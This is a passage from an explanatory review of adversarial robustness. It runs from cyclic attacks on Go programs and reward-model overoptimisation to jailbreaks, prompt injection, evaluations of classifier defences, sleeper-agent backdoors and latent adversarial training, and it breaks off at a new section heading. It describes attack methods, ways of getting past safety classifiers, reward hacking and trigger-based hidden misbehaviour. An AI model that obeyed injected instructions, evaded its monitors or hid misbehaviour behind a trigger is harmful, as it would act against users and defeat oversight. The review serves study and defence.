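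Human amateurs can beat the attacker, so its wins did not come from skill at Go. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Without further training, it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several leading programs in the same way. The programs therefore misjudged ring-shaped groups in general, beyond any single unusual sequence of moves.

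These results show that a system can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid. They don't establish how common such weaknesses are, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

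Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after KataGo had trained with it for longer, along with two new ones:

- **KataGo's own adversarial training.** The developer kept adding positions from newly discovered attacks, and the share of training games that started from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.
- **Repeated rounds.** The researchers trained KataGo against the current attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.
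- **A different kind of network.** KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer suspected that it had learned a local rule for judging whether a group was safe, and that the rule failed on large rings. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The last column compares the total compute used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the compute used to train the defended program.

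| Defended program | New attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Relative computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, ninth-round attacker | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
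| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, a new kind of exploit, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then needs to capture one in return, but Go's rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the capture. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained with the rule and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. A person could easily defend against the attack by not offering the stones.

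After nine rounds, KataGo could usually beat every attacker it had trained against, as long as it searched at least a little. But the ninth attacker, which KataGo had not trained against, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The attackers' rings differed only subtly to people, who would find them equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had not learned a general defense from the many examples it had seen.

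The repeated rounds also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go, although in principle better defence and better play need not conflict in the game. At 4,096 visits each, the original version beat the defended one in 66% of games.

The transformer was weaker than KataGo and had far less training. On their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers rate it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. The 467% in the table is misleadingly high because it includes the computing used for the original cyclic attacker. Adapting that attacker to the transformer took about 73% as much computing as training the transformer. Even before it was adapted, the attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, so the convolutional design can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

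The defences partly worked. KataGo could learn to resist any fixed attack with little computing, and new attacks generally needed more computing or stopped working when KataGo searched more deeply. For example, the separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But no defended program came close to matching an amateur, who can defend against all of these attacks almost every time.

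### Later work on Go and smaller games

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network and reduced the original cyclic attacker's average success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. The improvement is less significant than it seems because the test used an existing attacker. KataGo's adversarial training had also stopped the original attacker, but new ones still beat KataGo. The paper leaves other attacks to future work.

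KataGo has since moved to transformers, which it first supported in its July 2026 release and began using to generate training games in late August. The project describes these networks as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones. Its announcements cover playing strength and speed but not resistance to cyclic attacks. The experiment by Tseng and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that the new design will be enough to stop these attacks, though their transformer was much weaker.

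*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) examined similar programs on Connect Four and Chomp, games small enough for a computer to work out perfect play. The programs played strongly but failed to find the exact moves that perfect play required. Training them with more information about perfect play greatly reduced the gap. That remedy isn't available for full-size Go, where nobody can compute perfect play.

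### FAR.AI's argument about exploitable judges

KataGo's network judges positions, and the cyclic attacker won by reaching positions that the network judged badly. In March 2023, FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute where several of the Go researchers worked, argued that something similar could happen while developers train an advanced model to behave well. The argument in "AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems" goes like this:

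1. Many alignment proposals use a second model to judge the main one. For example, developers can train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use it to score the main model's answers.
2. Training changes the main model in whatever way raises its scores, whether the answers have improved or the judge has made a mistake.
3. As far as FAR.AI knew, no machine learning system for a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. The judge will therefore probably give some bad answers high scores.
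4. Training will tend to find these answers and make the main model produce more of them.

No human attacker is needed, as with the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The Go results made it harder to assume that a more capable judge would solve the problem.

The risk depends on how developers use the judge. FAR.AI rated it high when the main model is trained to win the judge's approval, including in schemes where AI systems help people assess work they couldn't assess alone. It rated the risk lower for models that only imitate human examples and for tests run after training, because in those cases the main model gets no reward for fooling the judge.

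Tests after training can still fail if developers use them repeatedly. Developers are unlikely to abandon an expensive model because it fails once, and will probably adjust the training and try again. If a test wrongly passes 5% of dangerous models and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 dangerous versions passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

FAR.AI subjectively estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transformed society, and a 35% chance that they never would. It was most enthusiastic about "fault-tolerant" alignment methods, which would work even if the judge had exploitable errors, but said the idea needed more development.

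The Go results are stronger evidence that capable judges have serious errors than that ordinary training will find those errors. Wang and colleagues were deliberately looking for a weakness and needed a carefully planned series of opponents to find one. Experiments on reward models test more directly whether ordinary training finds such errors.

### What happens to over-optimised reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) measured what happens when a language model is trained to score well with a flawed reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on its preferences, then optimised answers for a proxy's score while checking the gold model's score.

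The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve followed this formula:

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

R is the improvement in the gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

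For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at d ≈ 2.7, with an improvement of about 1.36. By d ≈ 7.4, the improvement has disappeared. A developer who looked only at the proxy's score could miss the decline.

The fall in the gold score is stronger evidence for FAR.AI's argument than a gap between the two scores would be. If the proxy's errors were random, normally distributed and unrelated to quality, choosing higher-scoring answers would still improve quality on average, though by less than the proxy score rose. A fall means that further optimisation is making the answers worse by the standard the proxy was supposed to represent. But the gold standard is also a model, so the experiment measures disagreement between two models rather than harm to people.

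Doing without a separate reward model isn't enough to avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences. They used GPT-4's comparisons of answers as a substitute for true quality and found the same rise and fall. The formula above fitted their results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the overall shape is better established than the exact equation.

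### Weak searches, harmless errors and better judges

One reply to FAR.AI is that training may search too weakly to find the judge's errors. The reward model experiments count against this as a general defence. Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation even with best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the main model. But a weak search may still miss rare errors, since a language model that never produces anything like the rings that KataGo misjudges will not be rewarded for them.

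Developers can also weaken the search by penalising the main model for moving too far from its starting point. FAR.AI points out that they already need such a penalty because reward models can give high scores to gibberish. But the penalty also limits how much the main model can learn from the judge. To find the best stopping point, developers need a more accurate measure of true quality than the judge's score.

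The errors might also be harmless. Gibberish is useless but easy to notice, and a model that writes overlong answers because the judge scores them highly isn't dangerous. FAR.AI accepts some errors, and would consider robustness solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. The reward model experiments measured declines in average quality, which are much less serious than a catastrophe. An exploitable judge is more worrying when its errors concern something people can't easily check, such as whether a complicated plan is safe.

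Another possible remedy is to keep updating the judge as training the main model exposes the judge's errors. Correcting a single known error may not be enough. When Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for the length of answers, over-optimisation didn't decrease and may have increased. More human judgements could help, but it is unclear how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect.

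The nine rounds of training in Go tested repeated updating, with mixed results. KataGo learned to beat each attacker, and training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo, so frequent updates might be practical for a developer. But the next attacker could still find another ring that worked.

Updating a judge could also be harder than updating KataGo, because people correcting a judge have to recognise bad answers themselves, whereas a lost game shows immediately that something has gone wrong. FAR.AI mentions a case in which people failed to notice that a system had learned to look as though it had grasped an object without doing so.

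## Language models: jailbreaks, prompt injection and their defences

In 2023, researchers who had spent years attacking image classifiers began attacking chatbots. Companies were training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and users kept finding ways around that training. Carlini, Tramèr, Schmidt and Kolter all co-wrote papers on attacking language models that year, and Croce and Andriushchenko, two of RobustBench's developers, did so in 2024. These researchers knew from their work on images that a defence has to survive adaptive attacks. They also had gradient search, but it turned out to work much less well on text.

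### Gradient search on text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but tokens are discrete, so an attack on text has to replace whole tokens. The gradient still gives a direction that would help the attack, but a small step in that direction usually ends at a point that matches no token. Replacing a token is a large change, and the gradient is a poor guide to its effect.

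The attacker also needs something to optimise. An attack on an image classifier can aim for one wrong label, but a chatbot could word a harmful reply in countless ways. Researchers therefore maximised the probability that the reply starts the way a harmful one would, because a chatbot that starts that way usually continues.

In "Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?", Carlini and colleagues tested two existing text attacks that could add 30 tokens to a conversation. The better one made GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, produce toxic text up to 84% of the time. It succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, an open chatbot trained to avoid such text.

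The attacks could have failed against Vicuna because it was robust or because they were weak. To find out, the researchers tested the attacks on problems known to have solutions. They ran GPT-2 on up to a million short token sequences and recorded those that made it produce a very unlikely next word. The attacks then had to make GPT-2 produce the same word. The better attack solved only 11% of the problems, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore very weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

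The same researchers also attacked chatbots that accept images. They ran projected gradient descent on the pixels and got toxic text every time. They conjectured that a better text attack would succeed too.

A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported such an attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It uses the gradient only to shortlist promising token replacements, then tries some of them on the model and keeps the best. They looked for a single string of tokens that would work on many requests and several open models at once. In one test on Vicuna, the attack made the model produce the exact target text in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for the best earlier method.

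The strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose parameters the researchers couldn't see, just as adversarial images often transfer between classifiers. Success rates reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were the most vulnerable because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's output.

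This confirmed the conjecture, but gradient attacks never became as dominant for text as they were for images, and people working by trial and error routinely do better. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, note that the attack normally takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens. The strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 photographs took 20 steps. The strings also tend to be gibberish, and in an October 2025 talk Biggio described the text attack as easy to detect.

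### A wrong label and a harmful answer

Rando and colleagues argue that the move to language models made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat, and an image classifier labels it "guacamole". A computer can check whether the attack succeeded by confirming that no pixel value changed by more than 8/255 and that the label is no longer "cat".

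Suppose an attacker asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions in 100 ways. The chatbot refuses 60 times, gives a vague or useless answer 30 times, and gives a detailed answer 10 times. The attack's success rate is 40% if every answer that isn't a refusal counts as harmful, but 10% if only detailed answers count. Even the lower figure may be too high, because most people can't tell whether the detailed instructions would produce a working bomb.

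The chatbot example also has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit. That limit ensures that the picture's correct label stays the same. A chatbot should never give bomb-making instructions, whatever the user types, so any text can be an attack. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model. Without an agreed limit, researchers find it hard to compare two defences or decide which attacks matter. For example, a chatbot that repeats harmful text supplied by the user has revealed nothing new.

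These gaps make defences harder to build. Mądry and colleagues could write down the worst case they were training against, and Cohen and colleagues could prove that no change below a stated size would alter the model's answer. Neither approach has a clear counterpart when developers can't define the harm or list the possible attacks.

Attacks and defences are also hard to evaluate. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether answers are harmful, but an attack may fool the judge too. A defence that filters its answers with the same judge would get a perfect score even if the judge were often wrong. A chatbot that refuses everything is perfectly safe, so researchers also have to measure usefulness, which is harder for a general assistant than for a classifier with one task. Companies also update commercial chatbots without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable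 to repeat a test.

A successful prompt injection is easier to define than a successful jailbreak. If hidden instructions in a web page make an assistant send an email that its user didn't ask for, a program can check whether the email was sent. But the attacker can still write anything, the assistant may take many steps before the harm occurs, and a realistic test needs a simulated environment with email, files and other tools.

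### Arguments that the new problem is easier

Some researchers think jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a chatbot only has to avoid the same outputs in every conversation. An image classifier has to output "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but not for a picture of a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that a user can break a harmful question into parts that look harmless. Some defences look for signs of harmful output in a model's internal activity, but other researchers have found ways around them.

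Carlini gave another reason for optimism in answer to a question after his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. An image can have a million values that vary continuously, while a prompt might have a thousand words, each from a list of about 100,000 tokens. The attacker therefore has far fewer possible inputs to choose from, so he thought defending language models "might be easier".

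He was more worried that nobody would be able to tell when someone had solved it. He compared language models to ordinary software, in which people have to find the bugs one at a time. Image classifiers had been an unusually convenient exception, because researchers could find their errors automatically with gradient descent. He expected the same false claims of robustness about language models, but no quick way to expose them.

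Rando and colleagues discuss three other objections to their pessimism. The first is that the field looks less tidy because it has finally begun to study real attacks. They accept that demonstrating a real danger is useful even when nobody can define it precisely. The second is that several imperfect safeguards together may make harm unlikely enough. They agree that this protects users but worry that companies will keep the details secret, which prevents outsiders from testing the safeguards properly. The third is that newer models seem harder to attack. They reply that this may reflect progress on typical attacks but not on the worst case, which matters more as models become more capable.

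### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken thirteen image defences in the same way five years earlier. Developers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the twelve, but they had usually tested them on fixed lists of old attacks or on general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defence.

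The researchers used four kinds of attack. One followed gradients, one trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, and one had a language model repeatedly modify the most promising attempts. For the fourth, they ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. They chose the automated attack that seemed most likely to work on each defence, and checked successful attacks by hand.

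| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | PIGuard | 71% |
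| A hidden check that the attacker isn't meant to know about | Data Sentinel | 100% |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't meant to know about | MELON | 95% |

Testing with a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. On AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an assistant uses tools such as email, old attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

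MELON is a defence against prompt injection that runs the assistant a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the assistant tries to take the same actions again, they probably came from hidden instructions and not from the user. Knowing how this check worked raised attackers' success rate from 76% to 95%.

The defences can't be ranked by these percentages, because the researchers tested them on different tasks. The researchers also gave their attacks plenty of computing power and, for the detectors, access to the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. But the people in the competition had less information and still got past every defence they faced. On a subset of the tests, at least one of the hundreds of participants succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. This doesn't mean that a typical participant would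 beat the automated search.

The three defences that trained on examples of attacks failed for much the same reason as Redwood's injury filter, which also learned from fixed collections of examples. Mądry and colleagues computed fresh attacks throughout training for image models. Doing the same for text is hard if each attack takes 256,000 queries, and attacks that need fewer queries may be too weak to teach the model much.

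Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are useful for stopping unskilled attackers. They conclude that testing a language model defence is more like computer security, where experts design attacks by hand, than like research on adversarial images. They recommend that developers try to break their own defences by hand and make it easy for others to try.

### More time to reason

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers can let them do so for longer. OpenAI tested this as a defence that requires no training on attacks. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) measured how longer reasoning affected attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini.

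In one experiment, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained the answer. The researchers added instructions to the page to output a particular word instead. In most settings, the attack's success rate fell to zero as the model reasoned for longer. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they hid instructions in arithmetic problems. For a given strength of attack, enough reasoning made the attack very unlikely to succeed. A little more reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first, because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

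These results look much better than those of Nasr and colleagues, but the attacks on the web page were simple instructions that nobody had optimised against the model. The rules were also unusually clear, since any output of the forbidden word counted as a failure.

OpenAI also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they were facing. They collected 20 successful attacks at each level, then tried each level's attacks on the other four:

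| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of attacks from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

At the highest level, people needed about twice as many attempts as at the lowest. This gain was similar to that from Redwood's adversarial training, and the model was still easy to attack for anyone willing to try a couple of dozen times.

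Extra reasoning barely helped when the rules were unclear. An automated attacker rewrote requests for harmful information, often by removing any sign of bad intent, and succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues blamed the scoring more than the model, because the model's rules allowed it to answer many of the rewritten requests. This is the problem of definition that Rando and colleagues described, and more reasoning can't solve it because reasoning can help a model apply its developers' rules but can't fill in missing ones.

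This defence requires more computing for every answer, but longer reasoning also generally improves a model's ordinary answers, whereas adversarial training on images made classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures. The defence gives attackers a new target, because they can try to make the model reason less. The researchers found a prompt that did this, and noted that developers could watch for unusually short reasoning.

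*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller, open models benefited too. But when the attacker could read the reasoning as well as the final answer, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One possible reason is that a longer text has more places for something harmful to appear. If each step had a 0.1% chance of revealing something harmful, the overall chance would be about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000.

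Reasoning may also work best when combined with other defences. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra compute helped most in models that were already fairly robust, for example from adversarial training.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic chose a narrower goal in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which was to stop people without expert knowledge from using a chatbot to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a person would need detailed and reliable answers to many questions, so the researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a subject. This threat model has a specific attacker with a specific purpose, as Gilmer and colleagues had asked for.

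The defence adds two classifiers to the chatbot. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and can cut it off. To train them, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not advice on obtaining restricted chemicals. Language models then generated training examples from the list, including translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. If a new danger appears, the developers can change the list and generate new examples.

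Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, though some extracted harmful information.

The prototype also refused many harmless requests, so the researchers built a more practical version. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, while the unguarded model refused 14%. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of attacks were on the prototype, so they don't show that the practical version would have withstood them.

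Later attacks broke a system of this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that disguised the request or the answer so that neither classifier recognised it. The disguises also made the chatbot less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, one attack reduced its accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. This difference suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

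The researchers responded with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. To make it cheaper, they then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which passes on only the roughly 10% of exchanges that look suspicious. They paid people to attack each system and counted a serious weakness whenever an attack got useful answers to more than five of eight questions:

| System | Serious weaknesses | Attackers' queries | Weaknesses per million queries |
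| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 19 |
| One classifier that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 9 |

The rate fell by half, but the numbers are small. If the single classifier had been no better than the old system, attackers would have found about four weaknesses in it on average, and two or fewer about one time in five by luck. Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

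Their final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which estimates whether an exchange is harmful by taking a weighted sum of some of the numbers the chatbot's network computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the network produces those numbers anyway. The system sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier and combines the two estimates.

The final system uses less than a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier that reads both request and answer. That classifier used about 50% more than the older pair, so the final system should use less than 4% as much as the pair. When Anthropic ran it on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, whereas the practical version from 2025 refused an extra 0.38%. People attacked the final system for more than 1,700 hours without finding a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions.

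This is an improvement in cost, and probably in robustness too. It is consistent with the finding that adaptive attacks beat other detectors, because Anthropic set a much higher bar for success, requiring an attack to get answers to all eight questions. An attack with an independent 70% chance of working on each question would meet that bar only about 6% of the time. The standard makes sense if a weapon-maker needs every answer, but it is a poor guide to dangers where one answer, or one email sent to the wrong person, is enough to cause harm.

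The evidence also comes from the company that built the defence. It paid outsiders to attack the system, which is better than testing it alone. But it withheld some details of the original design for security reasons, so independent researchers would find it hard to run the kind of white-box test that exposed weaknesses in so many image defences.

### Alignment or security?

People disagree about whether a jailbreak is a failure of alignment or of security. The argument for alignment is that developers trained the model not to help people build weapons, but with the right wording it helps them anyway. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini told alignment researchers that it was easy to make a model look aligned on ordinary requests, but that they needed it to be aligned in the worst case. Zou and colleagues likewise describe current training as a repair to a model that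 can already produce harmful content, and suggest looking for a completely different approach.

One argument for treating jailbreaks as a security problem is that the harmful goal comes from the user. A jailbroken chatbot does what its user asks, which does not show that the model has goals of its own. A second argument is that developers can prevent the harm without changing the model. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, stop a dangerous answer from reaching the user, although the chatbot would still write it.

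Prompt injection fits the description of a security problem even better. The attacker is an outsider, the victim is the user, and the damage, such as stolen data or deleted files, is familiar from computer security. The assistant acts against its user, as a misaligned one might, but it does so because it treats an attacker's text as a legitimate instruction.

Christiano's distinction between benign and malign failures doesn't settle the question. He called a failure malign if a model competently pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. A jailbroken model can competently help make a weapon, which its developers didn't intend, but it is pursuing the attacker's goal.

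Whether jailbreaks are a security problem or an alignment problem affects what developers should test. To judge security, they should attack the whole system, including its filters, and measure how much effort an attack takes. Judging alignment requires studying the model without its filters, because a good filter can hide what the model would do. Most jailbreaks seem better described as a security problem, since they need someone who wants the harm. But they are also evidence about alignment, because they show that a model trained to behave well on familiar requests can still behave badly on unusual ones.

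A classifier that checks a model's answers can block a dangerous one whether a user tricked the model into writing it or the model produced it unprompted. Sharma and colleagues mention misalignment as one of the threats that a new constitution could cover. But developers would have to describe the harmful outputs in advance, and a misaligned model might do damage through outputs that look ordinary.

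## Adversarial training against hidden misbehaviour

A misaligned model might behave well in every test and misbehave only when it gets the right opportunity. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini argued that if no attacker can make a model deceive its users, it won't do so by chance. If that is true, attacks should expose a model that hides its misbehaviour.

### What the argument assumes

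Carlini's conclusion follows if three things are true:

1. The attacker can put the model in any situation it will meet in use.
2. The attacker's search finds a harmful failure if there is one.
3. Someone recognises the failure when it happens.

The second assumption often fails, as shown by the many defences that looked strong under weak attacks. The third is doubtful when a model's output is too complicated for people to judge. But hidden misbehaviour is mainly a problem for the first, because a model might misbehave only in situations that testers can't create.

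Suppose first that a model's failures really are random. It misbehaves at a fixed but unknown rate, and before testing, every rate seemed equally likely. If it passes n tests, the chance that it misbehaves at least once in the next m uses is:

m / (n + m + 1)

After a million tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% in the next 10,000 uses and 50% in the next million. Ordinary testing is therefore reassuring only if there are far more tests than uses. An attacker who can make failures more frequent would learn more from the same number of tests.

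A misaligned model's failures might be deliberate. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has published. A model could check a proposed pair by multiplying them, but a tester would have to find the right pair before showing it to the model. A model that misbehaved only on seeing the primes would pass every test today, and could start misbehaving as soon as someone published them. Carlini's argument fails here because the model may eventually receive an input that no present-day attacker can produce.

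The same problem arises with any condition that is easier for a model to check than for a tester to fake. A date is a weak example, since a tester can tell the model that the year is 2030. A model could instead misbehave only after seeing evidence that is harder to forge, such as several years of consistent news.

A model that can't tell tests from real use can still misbehave at random and might pass every test by chance. With a million tests and a million uses, its best strategy gives it a 25% chance of passing every test and then misbehaving at least once. With a million tests and 10,000 uses, the chance falls to about 0.4%. So Carlini's argument is much stronger when tests and real use look the same to the model.

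### A model with a planted trigger

In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training could remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. They planted one that made a language model behave harmfully when its prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training often failed to remove such backdoors. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues note in "Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs" (2024) that this training could even strengthen them.

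Adversarial training can hide misbehaviour rather than remove it if it teaches the model to recognise its trigger better. Suppose the model misbehaves when the year is 2024, but also sometimes when a prompt merely mentions the future. An attacker who doesn't know the trigger finds some prompts about the future that cause the misbehaviour, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. The model can satisfy this training by giving up the harmful behaviour or by learning that those prompts aren't the real trigger. Nothing in the training data favours the first solution. If the model learns the second, it will do better on the developer's tests and still misbehave in 2024.

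A tester could have found this trigger by typing the right year. The experiment therefore shows what can go wrong when testers miss a trigger they could have found. A trigger that nobody can produce would be a more extreme case.

### Describing a situation instead of creating it

In 2019, while working at OpenAI, Hubinger had developed a possible solution called relaxed adversarial training. It built on Christiano's plan to train an adversary to look for catastrophic failures. In the relaxed version, the adversary doesn't have to produce an input that makes the model fail. It only has to describe one, for example as "an input that contains the prime factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges how the model would behave, and training penalises the model by:

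P(the description fits a situation in use) × P(the model misbehaves, if it does)

For example, if the overseer estimates a 10% chance that the model will encounter the factors and a 50% chance that it would then misbehave, the penalty is their product, 0.05, and no one has to factor the number to calculate it.

The first probability also deals with unfair descriptions. An adversary could propose "a situation in which the model does something terrible", where any model would fail by definition. Christiano had wanted to forbid such descriptions. Hubinger's formula makes them harmless, because a safe model is very unlikely to get into such a situation and so receives almost no penalty.

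The second probability is hard to estimate because the overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody can write. It has to work out what the model would do by examining its internals. Hubinger's overseer was a strengthened version of the model, such as a person who could consult the model while thinking. It would need to have more information about the model than the model had about itself. Hubinger concluded that the method had little chance of working without much better ways to examine the internals of neural networks.

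One reader objected that the penalty might teach a misaligned model to hide its bad behaviour from the overseer. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the overseer only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. At that stage, developers would face ordinary overfitting rather than a model trying to trick them. His reply assumes that the overseer starts early enough and never misses the change.

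### Attacking the model's internal state

Latent adversarial training also avoids having to find the input, but it doesn't need an overseer. The attacker directly changes the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, credit earlier posts by Christiano, Hubinger and Adam Jermyn for the idea of using the method against failures that developers can't foresee. Other researchers had already used it to make image classifiers more robust to small perturbations.

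Split a network into two parts, with f for the layers up to some chosen point and g for the rest, so that its output for an input x is g(f(x)). The standard objective for images is then:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(g(f(x + δ)), y) ]

The latent version is:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

The latent version differs only in where the attacker adds δ. It still uses a norm ball, searches by projected gradient descent, and copies the correct output from the unaltered example.

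Latent adversarial training perturbs a language model's activations instead of its inputs. Activations vary continuously, like pixel values, so gradient search avoids the difficulty it has with discrete tokens. The method could also help with triggers that testers can't produce, such as the factors of a very large number. If a model computes an internal signal indicating that the factors are present, an attacker might be able to switch that signal on without knowing the factors.

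Casper and his co-authors attack a model's activations only to bring out failures that might otherwise appear later. They don't assume that anyone will tamper with the activations once the model is in use, so Gilmer and colleagues' objection that no real attacker stays inside a norm ball doesn't apply to their work.

Copying the original label is harder to defend for activations than for images. A person can check that a small change to a photograph has left the subject the same. Nobody can look at altered activations and say what situation they represent, and some represent none, because no real input would produce them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge finding no principled way to choose ε, the limit on the size of the change. If ε is too small, the allowed changes may not include the state that the real trigger would cause. If it is too large, training may teach the model to ignore information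 it needs.

### First results with latent attacks

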